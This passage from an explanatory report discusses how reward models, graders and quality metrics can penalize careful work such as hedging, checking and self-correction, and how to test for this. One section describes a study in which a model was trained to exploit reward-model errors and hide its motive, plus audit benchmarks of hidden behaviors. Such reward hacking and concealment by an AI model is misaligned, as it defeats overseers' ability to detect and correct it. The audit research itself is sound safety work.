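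Some questions deserve a penalty because they are unnecessary. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model had to work out what a speaker was referring to, and each question reduced its reward. Before training, the model asked in 52% of the cases that needed no question and failed to ask in 74% of the ambiguous ones. Its average reward was 0.486, compared with 0.584 for never asking. A trained version asked in all of the ambiguous cases and none of the clear ones, and its average reward was 0.938. The penalty was therefore small enough for useful questions to increase the reward.

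The right penalty for asking a clarifying question depends on how much the user minds being interrupted. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trained a model under an adjustable penalty and improved its average reward at every setting.

### Going back to correct a step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of just the final answer. Its training data usually include a flawed solution only up to the first mistake, on the assumption that everything afterward is wrong. That assumption fails for models that backtrack to fix their mistakes.

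*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three process reward models on two sets of solutions. Every solution reached the correct answer, but each one in the second set contained a mistake that the model writing it had corrected.

| Process reward model | Error-free solutions accepted | Self-corrected solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork | 93% | 59% |
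| Math-Shepherd | 79% | 27% |

These errors are clearly more common in self-corrected work, but the correction itself may not be the whole cause. Solutions that contain mistakes probably come from harder problems, and going back to fix mistakes adds steps. Random grading errors can penalize thorough solutions simply because they have more steps. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of correct steps at random and rejects any solution with a flagged step, it accepts 82% of flawless ten-step solutions but only 55% of flawless thirty-step ones.

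Yang and colleagues also did not test solutions with uncorrected mistakes, so the experiment lacks the most important comparison. A grader may reasonably score a solution with no mistakes higher than one that needed a correction, but it is inverted if it scores a solution lower for correcting a mistake than for leaving it in.

Their fix changes the training labels. A step that builds on an earlier mistake still counts as wrong, but one that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach counts as right. When the resulting process reward model picked the best of 64 solutions on a standard math test, 81.6% of its picks were correct, compared with 77.8% for the next-best model. On a harder competition test, it only tied for first. Yang and colleagues did not report the model's results on the two original sets, so the evidence that it treats self-correction more fairly is indirect.

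*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) presents a process reward model still based on the old assumption that a solution is wrong if any step is wrong. Its appendix acknowledges that this assumption fails when a model backtracks, and outlines a way to judge only the reasoning the model has not retracted.

The opposite error, accepting a flawed step, also occurs. A common automatic method labels a step correct if a model can continue from it to the right answer, so a bad step is labeled correct when the model repairs it later. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) has a language model check whether the later reasoning fixed a flaw in the step, and relabels the step as incorrect if so.

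A grader can penalize a mistake without penalizing its correction. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) penalizes steps only in solutions with correct answers, and gives invalid steps the largest penalty. Fixing a mistake is therefore still rewarded as long as the total deduction is smaller than the reward for a correct answer.

### What is a fair price for checking?

Checking takes time and computing power, so some charge for it is reasonable. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses L points, and a check raises the chance of being right by Δ. If the grader deducts c points for the check, checking raises the expected score only when

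Δ(1 + L) > c.

*Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) derives essentially this condition for a model that can use tools to re-examine a video. If the scoring deducts 0.1 points for a check and nothing for errors, a check is worthwhile only when it raises accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. If the scoring also deducts one point for an error, the threshold falls to 5 percentage points.

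To tell a fair deduction from an inverted signal, a developer has to compare the deduction with the real cost of the check. Suppose a check costs five cents and raises accuracy by two percentage points. It is worth making if a wrong answer does more than $2.50 of harm, as it easily might on a tax return but not in a trivia game. A fair deduction lowers the score only for checks that aren't worth making, so a signal that lowers the score for a worthwhile check on the tax return is inverted. The developer has to make this comparison separately for easy and hard work, because an average can hide a large benefit on the hard cases.

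Many of the checks that models make have little effect. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what eight models did on math problems after reaching a first answer. More than 90% of the re-checks did not change whether the answer was correct. This extra reasoning used 17% to 48% of all tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also re-checked more on easier problems. Stopping them early saved 24.5% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points.

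However, re-checks had another benefit when used as training data. When Kang and colleagues trained two other models on solutions with six candidate answers instead of one, accuracy rose by about four points, almost entirely because the models' first answers improved. A developer who judged re-checks only by how often they corrected an answer would miss this benefit.

### Penalties on length

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes three common ways to shorten a model's reasoning: capping its length during training, giving the model a target length, and rewarding correct answers that are shorter than other attempts at the same problem.

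Length penalties can favor guessing. Suppose a model tries a hard problem eight times. Two attempts work out the answer in 3,000 words, one guesses it in 300, and five fail. The guess earns the largest reward because it is the shortest correct answer. According to *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), length penalties can fall disproportionately on some correct answers, and accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than the model needs.

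Having no length penalty causes problems too. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), a model trained without one learned to write longer and longer answers while its reasoning stayed about the same length. But newer reward models are biased against long correct solutions, which shows that a correction for padding can go too far.

Several developers now reduce the length penalty on hard problems. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) weakens it for correct answers when few attempts succeed, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) applies it only when enough attempts succeed. *Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trims only unusually long answers to problems that the model solved on every attempt. This cut token use by 78% and raised accuracy on a competition math test. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) used another adaptive penalty to shorten two models' answers by 28% and 40%,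 but accuracy fell by up to 2.5 points. These results suggest that much of the removed text was unnecessary, but average accuracy doesn't show whether a model also dropped some useful checks.

### Penalties on tool use

*Translate-R1* (Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the same penalty can be harmless on easy work and damaging on hard work. The researchers trained a small model on tasks in 22 languages and let it call a translation tool up to twice per task. One version had no penalty for translations, another lost 0.1 points per call, and a third was penalized only if enough of its attempts at the same task had succeeded without the tool. The table shows results on multiple-choice questions.

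| Charge for translating | Accuracy, major languages | Accuracy, low-resource languages | Share of allowed calls used, low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.3% | 49.3% | 1% |
| None | 82.3% | 76.0% | 66% |
| 0.1 points per call | 82.0% | 48.7% | 1% |
| Only after success without the tool | 80.7% | 74.5% | 48% |

Translation did not improve accuracy in major languages such as French, so the flat penalty removed unnecessary work. In low-resource languages such as Hausa, the penalty lowered the model's accuracy by 27 points.

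Translating would still have earned a higher average score after the penalty, but training failed to teach the model to do it. At 76% accuracy, a model that made two calls on every question would have averaged 0.56 points after the penalty, while the model that almost never translated averaged about 0.48.

Jayarao and colleagues explain that a correct guess made without the translation tool gets a higher reward than a correct answer made with it, so each lucky guess makes the model less likely to use the tool. The model also rarely used the tool to begin with, so it had few chances to learn its value. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) similarly warns that strong penalties early in training can teach models to avoid tools altogether. In Jayarao and colleagues' experiment, changing the size of the penalty for using the tool did not help, but delaying the penalty until the model had shown it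 could manage without the tool did.

Another fix is to penalize only unnecessary tool calls, but its effect depends on how "necessary" is defined. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) has an AI judge treat a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without it. By that definition, using a calculator to confirm a sum is unnecessary, so the penalty could discourage useful double-checking. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) instead allows some extra calls without penalty, such as two on a task that needs four.

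## Which experiments can show that a signal penalizes care?

Anyone who relies on an oversight signal can test whether it penalizes care, ideally before using it for pay, promotion or training. The first step is to write down the target behavior and the careful behaviors that the signal might penalize. Suppose a company uses a reward model to train an assistant that answers medical questions. The target is accurate answers that flag real doubt. The reward model might penalize hedging, checking a source, asking which drugs the user takes or recommending a doctor. To find more such behaviors, the company can ask which careful acts take extra time or words, which disclose a problem, and which its grader is unlikely to understand.

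The company then needs a measure of the target that does not depend on the signal, such as a panel of doctors or an answer key checked by specialists. A second AI grader is cheaper but may share the first one's fault. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) counts a preference as a bias only if a reward model favors some feature and an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disfavors it. If the reward model and the judge both disliked warranted hedges, as several AI judges have done, this method would miss the bias.

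### Matched pairs

Matched pairs provide the most direct evidence that care itself lowers a score. For each question, the experimenter uses four answers, two correct and two incorrect, with one of each pair showing care and the other not, as Fein and colleagues did for hedging.

Hedging does not change whether an answer is right, but other careful behaviors do, so the experimenter has to account for differences in correctness. Suppose the company's reward model gives these average scores to answers that describe checking a source and answers that don't.

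| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Describes a check | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| No check | 7.5 | 4.5 |

Describing a check lowers the score by half a point whether or not the answer is right, but a right answer scores three points more than a wrong one. Checking therefore raises the expected score if it improves accuracy by more than 0.5/3, or about 17 percentage points. The experimenter needs both the scores from the matched pairs and a separate estimate of how much the check improves the work.

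Some care leaves no trace in the finished text. To test whether a speed score penalizes an extra check, for example, a manager can randomly choose which tasks workers do with the check and compare the scores for those tasks with the scores for the rest.

Human graders who see two nearly identical answers side by side may guess the purpose of the test. If they normally rate answers one at a time, each grader should see only one version. The experimenter should also try several wordings of the hedge, because a grader may dislike a clumsy one without disliking hedges in general.

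### How many pairs are enough?

If the signal is indifferent to care, the careful version should win half the pairs. The usual standard is a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. Such a test raises a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no preference, and detects a real preference of the chosen size four times in five. If the careful version's true win rate is p, the number of pairs needed is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (0.5 − p)]².

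| True win rate of the careful version | Pairs needed to test one behavior | Pairs needed per behavior when testing 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 783 | about 1,490 |
| 40% | 194 | about 370 |
| 30% | 47 | about 90 |

The last column corrects for testing many behaviors at once. If the signal penalizes none of them, testing 20 behaviors at the 5% level still yields one false alarm on average. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each behavior is tested at the 0.25% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it nearly doubles the number of pairs needed.

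The formula assumes independent pairs, so ten rewrites of each of 80 questions don't count as 800 pairs. It also applies separately to correct and wrong answers. Hosking and colleagues paid their crowdworkers £0.60 per pair. At that rate, testing one behavior on 783 pairs of each kind would cost about £940. Testing a reward model costs far less, because the experimenter only has to run it.

When the signal produces numerical scores, the experimenter should report the average difference as well as the win rate, since one loss of three points outweighs five wins of half a point each.

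### Why both versions need rewriting

Experimenters usually create matched pairs by having a language model add or remove a feature, but the model tends to change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this problem in *RATE* with a feature that should not matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that began with one.

A reward model gave one of these reviews a score of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote the review to begin with a consonant and also fixed the typos without being asked, and the new version scored −5.6. Comparing the two scores suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, but the typo fixes may account for some or all of the difference.

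The remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o changed the review back to begin with a vowel, but the typos were still gone and the score was still −5.6. RATE compares the two rewritten versions:

effect of the feature = score after removing and restoring it − score after removing it.

Here the effect is zero, as it should be. For reviews that lack the feature, the procedure adds it first and then removes it. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, comparing the original reviews or using only one rewrite showed a growing false penalty for vowels. The estimate from the double rewrite stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

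Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on whether the model is adding or removing the feature, and their effect on the score must not depend on whether the feature is present. The first assumption is doubtful for some careful behaviors. Adding a verification step makes an answer longer and removing one makes it shorter, so a second rewrite doesn't separate the effect of checking from the effect of length. An experimenter could add a third version with the same amount of extra text but no check.

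Reber and colleagues also found that adding a feature to answers that lack it can have a quite different effect from removing it from answers that have it. Removal is the more relevant test for a developer worried that training will drive out a model's own hedges, because those hedges may be in more sensible places than ones the experimenter inserts.

Wang and colleagues used a simpler safeguard. They made both versions by rewriting the same original, once to include the feature and once to exclude it. For their final tests, they repeated this with models from three companies, because a preference that appears with all three is less likely to come from one model's habits.

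### Planted work

Matched pairs don't show how graders behave on an ordinary day, when they may be tired or in a hurry. To find out, an experimenter can put work of known quality into the live queue. *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), by England's exam regulator, Ofqual, describes how this works in exam marking. Senior examiners choose some student responses and agree on a definitive mark for each. Other examiners then receive these responses among their ordinary work, typically at a rate of about 5%, without knowing which they are.

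The planted items can reveal an inversion only if they include very careful work as well as ordinary competent work. If all of them were typical answers, the check would show only whether graders mark typical answers correctly. Suppose graders accept 80% of the ordinary items and 60% of the very careful ones. Detecting that difference takes about 82 items of each kind, which means a queue of roughly 3,300 items if 5% of them are planted.

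METR, an AI evaluation organization, studied how often software maintainers would accept AI-written code, compared with the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. To calibrate these graders, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know which changes were which, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

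The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 planted human-written changes. METR therefore reports every result as a percentage of that baseline, so a model whose changes the maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%. Because the sample is small, the true baseline could be from about 54% to 80%. Some of the rejections may also have been reasonable, since a project's standards can change after it accepts code.

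Dividing by the baseline corrects for graders who are too strict with everyone, but not for graders who penalize care. If maintainers were especially likely to reject long, thorough changes, a model that wrote them would still be at a disadvantage. Detecting that would require comparing acceptance rates for more and less thorough human work.

A test that uses planted work fails if graders learn to recognize that work, for example because experts write in a different style or the same items appear repeatedly. Expert work can also differ from ordinary work in ways other than care, so an experimenter can plant matched pairs that differ only in care and put the two versions in different graders' queues.

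### Blind regrading

Experts can also rescore work that the signal has already graded, without seeing the original scores. Careful work that the signal penalized would be among the low-scoring items, but a random sample will contain few of these. The experimenter therefore oversamples low-scoring items and reweights the results to correct for this.

Suppose a grader has scored 10,000 items and put 1,000 of them in its lowest band. Experts then regrade 200 random items from that band and 200 from the rest as careless, competent or excellent. Each low-band item in the sample represents 5 items (1,000/200), and each of the others represents 45 (9,000/200).

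| Experts' verdict | In the low-band sample | In the other sample | Estimated total in the low band | Estimated total in the rest | Share that the grader scored low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 100 | 20 | 500 | 900 | 36% |
| Competent | 40 | 150 | 200 | 6,750 | 3% |
| Excellent | 60 | 30 | 300 | 1,350 | 18% |

The grader is good at catching careless work, but it is about six times as likely to give a low score to excellent work as to competent work. Without the reweighting, the experimenter would greatly overestimate how often excellent work gets a low score, because 60 of the 90 excellent items in the two samples came from the low band.

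Low-scoring items usually score higher when graded again, because some of them got low scores by bad luck, so an improvement alone is not evidence of an inversion. But random grading errors should push competent work into the low band at least as often as excellent work, so they can't explain the gap between 3% and 18%.

Having experts regrade the work can show that better work scored lower, but not that care caused the lower scores, since the best workers may have received the hardest items. The experts may also share the grader's blind spots and so confirm its mistakes. To test whether care lowers the score, the experimenter can remove the careful feature from excellent items that scored low and have the grader score them again.

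### Selecting or training for the signal

An optimization test measures what happens to the target when someone pursues the signal. In the cheapest version, a model writes several answers to each question, the signal picks the best, and experts compare that answer with a random one. If the signal and the target follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the expected change in the target, in standard deviations, is

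ρ × E(n),

where E(n) is the average highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 16 answers, E(n) is about 1.77. With a correlation of −0.2, picking the best of 16 by the signal lowers the target by about 0.35 standard deviations on average. With 64 answers the loss is about 0.47. Detecting a drop of 0.35 takes about 125 questions, if experts grade one selected and one random answer to each.

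Careless answers in the pool can hide the signal's penalty on careful ones, as the guessers' answers did in the first section's example. Removing careless answers before the test helps, as does comparing the signal's picks with the experts'.

Training a model on the signal is a more realistic test but takes more compute. Jayarao and colleagues trained the same model with and without a penalty for using a translation tool. Training can amplify behavior that was rare at the start. The results also depend on what the model believes about its grader, which Højmark and colleagues varied separately.

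A drop in the target shows that optimizing for the signal does harm, but doesn't identify which behavior the signal penalizes. Matched pairs can identify that behavior, but the penalty they reveal may not matter in training. Wang and colleagues point out that a model may never learn to exploit a reward model's bias if the favored text is very unlike what the model normally writes. Experimenters should therefore run both tests if they can.

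### Finding faults that nobody suspected

To build matched pairs, an experimenter must first suspect a particular behavior. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to find candidate behaviors in human preference data.

They first convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to describe these differences using 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. A second model checks the description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop features whose descriptions don't hold up. Finally, they estimate how each feature affects the chance of being chosen:

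P(A is chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the strength of the feature in answer A relative to answer B, ℓ is the difference in length, and σ is the same curve that the Bradley-Terry formula uses to turn scores into probabilities.

In HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot answers, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's win rate by 14 percentage points. Giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised it by 7 points. Reddit users favored definitive, unqualified answers by 8 points, while participants in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about contentious subjects, disfavored definitive opinions by the same amount. A developer who combines datasets may therefore reward definitive answers in some comparisons and penalize them in others.

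Movva and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, so the 14-point penalty doesn't show that people rejected warranted doubt. The feature also combines honest uncertainty with evasion, which matched pairs could test separately.

Wang and colleagues searched for biases in a reward model. A language model read answers with their scores and proposed features that might explain the differences. The researchers tested each feature on rewritten pairs of answers, kept the most promising proposals and asked for variations. One line of search started with spelling errors, which the reward model penalized, and ended with triple spaces between words, which it rewarded. Of the 17 biases that reached the last stage, 10 passed a strict test on new questions.

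When users asked about plausible but made-up events, a leading reward model from Skywork scored answers with specific invented details 2.52 points higher on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap predicts that people would choose the invented answer 93% of the time, but the AI judge chose it 16% of the time.

Wang and colleagues tested what their search might miss by adding artificial preferences to a reward model's scores. The search worked best when the favored feature was neither very rare nor very common in the sampled answers. This seriously limits its use for finding penalties on care. If earlier training has taught a model never to hedge, its answers contain no hedges for the search to find, so the experimenter has to add careful behaviors to the list by hand.

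*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to explain why one answer outscored another. It tests each explanation by adding the supposedly favored behavior to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Even after the models were trained on the results of such tests, their explanations passed both only 38% to 48% of the time. Some may have failed because the answers were poorly rewritten, but a plausible explanation of a score still needs testing before anyone acts on it.

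### Planting a fault to test the audit

If an audit finds nothing, the signal may be sound or the auditors may have missed a fault. One way to test an audit method is to plant a fault and see whether people find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, but they planted the fault in a model instead of a signal.

Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate and penalizing answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and to conceal why it did so. It began to exploit the other five as well, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

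Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained or what was wrong with it. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's odd behavior to its beliefs about reward models and identify more than 90% of the errors.

| Team | Access | Working hours until the key discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | 11 | 31 |
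| 3 | The same, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Could only query the model | Failed after more than 14 | More than 70 |

The three successful teams all found the invented documents in the training data. This made the task easier than a real audit, where the fault may not be described in writing anywhere. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary semantic search, using the first team's query, ranked one of the documents 20th. They caution that four teams of different sizes are too few to rank the methods.

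A developer could test an audit of an oversight signal in the same way. One person would alter a copy of the reward model, for instance by deducting half a point from every correct answer that contains a hedge, and the auditors would look for the fault without knowing what it was. They should also receive some unaltered copies, to measure how often they report a fault that isn't there. Anthropic's exercise couldn't measure this because all of its teams investigated the same faulty model.

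Other researchers can now repeat and extend the exercise. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides an open model with the same kind of hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors among them and reports how well an AI agent could investigate them. The agent identified the behavior in 35.5% of attempts through ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best tool.

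Most of that improvement came from models trained on documents describing their behavior. With the best tool, the agent succeeded on more than 80% of these models, but the tool helped much less with models trained on examples of the behavior. An audit method that finds one kind of planted fault may miss another. Some tools also produced useful evidence that the agent ignored or misread, so developers should test the whole audit, not just its tools.

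Experimenters also need to confirm that the planted fault is present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them, requiring each to show its planted behavior on more than half of the relevant prompts and clearly more often than the original model. Only seven passed, so auditors who found nothing in the other six might have been right.

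### Retesting after a repair

An attempt to correct a reward model's bias can fail or introduce the opposite bias. Reber and colleagues retested a reward model designed to correct several biases in an earlier one, including a preference for length. A simple comparison of long and short answers suggested a large improvement. Double rewriting showed a smaller one and suggested that the new model might have begun to penalize complexity.

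Movva and colleagues repaired preference data from LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, and voters often favored harmful content instead. The researchers reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs where this pattern was strongest and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, with no measurable loss in other areas. Testing the new model on harmless requests could show whether it had come to favor needless refusals.

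A repair by He and colleagues adds the wrongly favored feature to answers that people had rejected, then trains the reward model to still score the other answer higher. This made their reward models harder to fool. But because the repair adds the feature only to losing answers, a reward model could learn to penalize the feature itself. If the feature is confident wording, for example, the repaired model might penalize justified confidence. The retest therefore has to include correct, confident answers as well as wrong ones.

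A retest also needs enough pairs to show that the penalty has gone. If the careful version still wins only 45% of the time after a repair, a test with 194 pairs would miss the remaining penalty about 72% of the time, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

It is better to decide in advance how large a remaining penalty is acceptable, and to require a confidence interval that excludes anything larger. If the careful version wins exactly half of 783 new pairs, the 95% interval runs from 46.5% to 53.5%, which rules out a true win rate of 45%. With 194 pairs, the interval runs from 43% to 57%, so 45% is still possible. The pairs should not have been used to design the repair. Training a model on the repaired signal will change its answers, so the developer should then run the test again on the new answers.

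## What can existing records show, and what can mislead the analyst?

An organization that has used an oversight signal for years can often check its own records for evidence that the signal penalizes careful behavior before paying for an experiment. Both methods require an independent measure of what the signal is meant to reward, to compare with the signal's scores. For example, a contractor that scores raters on speed may also have records of specialists' checks on some of each rater's answers.

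### Comparing diligent workers with one another

The analyst first separates diligent workers from careless ones using a third measure, such as logs of whether a rater opened the cited source. The analyst then correlates the score with the target across the whole pool and within each group. A correlation that is positive in the pool but negative among the diligent workers, as in the majority-agreement example, indicates an inversion by correlation.

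The analyst can't use the signal itself to define the groups. Counting the fastest half of the raters as diligent, for example, would exclude the slow, accurate raters whom the analyst is trying to find. Correlations within a group also tend to be weak, because its members differ less from one another than raters in the whole pool do. Finding no correlation among 30 diligent raters is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

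### Hospitals that found more blood clots

Surgery can cause blood clots in the veins, which are dangerous if they reach the lungs. Hospitals try to prevent them, and many US quality reports list how often they occur. But a hospital that scans more patients for clots will find more of them and look worse, a problem known as surveillance bias.

Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, tested for this with public quality data on 2,838 hospitals and Medicare claims for 954,926 surgical patients. They sorted the hospitals into quarters twice, once by a quality score based on size, accreditations and quality programs, and once by how often the hospitals scanned for clots. The table shows clot rates adjusted for patients' risk.

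| Hospitals sorted by | Measure | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score | Adherence to clot prevention | 93.3% | 95.5% |
| Quality score | Clots per 1,000 patients | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Use of scans | Scans per 1,000 patients | 32 | 167 |
| Use of scans | Clots per 1,000 patients | 5.0 | 13.5 |

The hospitals with the best quality scores did slightly more to prevent clots and reported a third more of them.

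Another possible explanation is that some hospitals had sicker patients, whose symptoms led to more scans. The table contains some evidence against this. The quarter of hospitals that scanned least reported about one clot for every six scans, while the additional scans in the quarter that scanned most came with only about one additional clot for every 16. If sicker patients alone explained the extra scanning, we would expect the extra scans to find clots about as often as the others. Ju, Chung and colleagues (2014) also repeated the analysis with clinically confirmed clots and detailed risk adjustment in *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates*, and scanning remained the dominant influence on clot rates.

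The direct link between prevention and reported clots was weak. Differences in prevention accounted for 4.2% of the variation in clot rates, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.2. For a correlation of that size, the p-value of 0.03 fits roughly 110 data points better than 2,838 hospitals, so the researchers may have grouped the hospitals and averaged each group's results, which usually makes a correlation look stronger.

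It is also unclear how much of the extra scanning was good care. *Evaluation of hospital factors associated with hospital postoperative venous thromboembolism imaging* (Chung, Ju and colleagues, 2014) found that teaching status, the local malpractice environment and market conditions drove much of the scanning. In an editorial quoted by MDedge, Edwin Livingston of JAMA, which published the original study, argued that high prevention rates might partly reflect unnecessary treatment. But even a worthwhile scan can only hurt a hospital's score, because it can add a clot to the hospital's count but can't remove one.

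Hospitals that scan more for clots could again look worse than their peers. In July, CMS (2026), the US agency that runs Medicare, adopted a new measure of clots after surgery. The same rule drops two measures of clot prevention from 2028, according to the Quality Reporting Center's *IQR Program Rule History*. The program cuts payments to hospitals that fail to report, but not to those with high clot rates.

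### When careful workers get the hardest work

Bilimoria and colleagues had to adjust for patients' risk because hospitals that take difficult cases would otherwise look worse than they are. The same problem can produce a false inversion among raters, for example, if each rater's score is the percentage of their answers that a reviewer accepts.

| Raters | Accepted, easy items | Accepted, hard items | Share of items that are hard | Overall score |
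|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 98% | 70% | 80% | 75.6% |
| Ordinary | 95% | 60% | 20% | 88.0% |

The careful raters do better than the ordinary raters on both easy and hard items, but score 12 points lower overall because their manager gives them most of the hard ones. With an equal mix of items, the careful raters would score 84% and the ordinary raters 77.5%. Giving careful raters most of the easy items would instead inflate their overall score and could hide a real penalty for careful work.

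It is best to compare workers on the same items. If they rarely share items, the analyst can estimate each item's difficulty from other workers' results on similar items. The analyst should not adjust for anything that careful work itself changes. For example, adjusting clot rates for the number of scans would remove the penalty for scanning from the analysis, but the published rates would still include it.

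### The four-hour antibiotic target

A rule change gives the analyst a natural experiment, because the same people work under two different signals. In 2004, US hospitals began reporting how many of their pneumonia patients received antibiotics within four hours of arrival. The goal was shortened from eight hours because elderly pneumonia patients who received antibiotics within four hours were less likely to die.

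The score counted only patients who left the hospital with a pneumonia diagnosis. Suppose 100 patients arrive with unclear symptoms and 30 of them have pneumonia. A doctor who immediately gives everyone antibiotics scores 100%, although 70 patients don't need them for pneumonia. A doctor who waits for test results and treats only the 30 with pneumonia scores 67% if 20 of them get antibiotics in time.

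*Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia* (Welker, Huston and McCue, 2008) compared patients admitted with a pneumonia diagnosis at a Baltimore hospital before and after the change. Both periods ran from November to April, in consecutive years, which limits seasonal differences. *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) made a similar comparison at St. John Hospital between the first halves of 2003 and 2005. The counts in the last two rows are calculated from the reported percentages.

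| | Baltimore, before | Baltimore, after | St. John, before | St. John, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted with a pneumonia diagnosis | 255 | 293 | 199 | 319 |
| Doctors later confirmed it | 190 (74.5%) | 196 (66.9%) | 151 (75.9%) | 188 (58.9%) |
| Doctors did not confirm it | 65 | 97 | 48 | 131 |

In Baltimore, the number of confirmed cases barely changed while unconfirmed cases rose by half. Under the target there, the average time to the first antibiotic fell only slightly, from 167 to 158 minutes. At St. John, unconfirmed cases nearly tripled. The share of patients treated within four hours rose from 54% to 66%, but mortality did not change significantly.

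Welker and colleagues also checked the admission diagnoses against criteria fixed in advance, and the share that met them fell from 45.9% to 33.8%. The share of wrong diagnoses thus rose from 54.1% to 66.2%, a relative increase of 22%. O'Reilly (2008) reported in *CMS metric may prompt excessive antibiotic use* that doctors had become 39% more likely to misdiagnose patients, but 39% is the fall in the odds of a correct diagnosis.

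Neither study had a comparison group, so other changes may have contributed. At St. John, for example, doctors also began taking blood cultures from many more patients before giving antibiotics. Dale Bratzler, who had helped conduct research supporting early treatment, told O'Reilly that one hospital wasn't enough to show a systematic problem. He added that a 2005 revision had excluded patients whose diagnosis was uncertain. The exclusion removes the penalty for waiting in unclear cases, but a hospital could abuse it by calling its late cases uncertain.

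National data showed much less change. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009) examined 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms from 2001 to 2005. After public reporting began, doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 11% of visits, up from 10%, and gave antibiotics in 35%, up from 34%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Hospitals with higher timing scores mainly had shorter waits for everyone, which is a real improvement.

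This study included patients whether or not doctors diagnosed pneumonia, while the two hospital studies included only those with the diagnosis. It also had a comparison group for one question, whether hospitals moved likely pneumonia patients ahead of others. An analyst can estimate such an effect as

(change in the affected group) − (change in the comparison group).

Average waits rose by 11 minutes for patients with respiratory symptoms and 6 minutes for everyone else. The estimate is therefore 5 extra minutes of waiting for respiratory patients, the opposite of queue-jumping, though chance could explain it.

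However, the national study did not check whether diagnoses were correct. It might also have missed an effect as large as the one in Baltimore, where pneumonia diagnoses rose by 15%. The same proportional increase nationally would have raised the rate from 10% to 11.5%, close to the 11% observed. Hospitals with money at stake may also have reacted more strongly. The study cites earlier research on hospitals paid bonuses for fast treatment, where those with higher scores more often gave antibiotics for the wrong conditions.

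The target probably did harm at some hospitals, but the national data make a large, widespread increase in unnecessary treatment unlikely. CMS changed the target to six hours in 2008 and dropped the antibiotic-timing measure in its 2012 rule. Wachter and colleagues concluded more broadly that results from patients with a known diagnosis may not apply to patients who don't have one yet. Early antibiotics can help patients known to have pneumonia, but that benefit doesn't by itself justify a deadline for diagnosing it.

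### When hiring creates a correlation

Personnel records usually leave out people the firm did not hire, just as the two hospital studies left out patients without a pneumonia diagnosis. This omission can make two unrelated qualities look negatively correlated.

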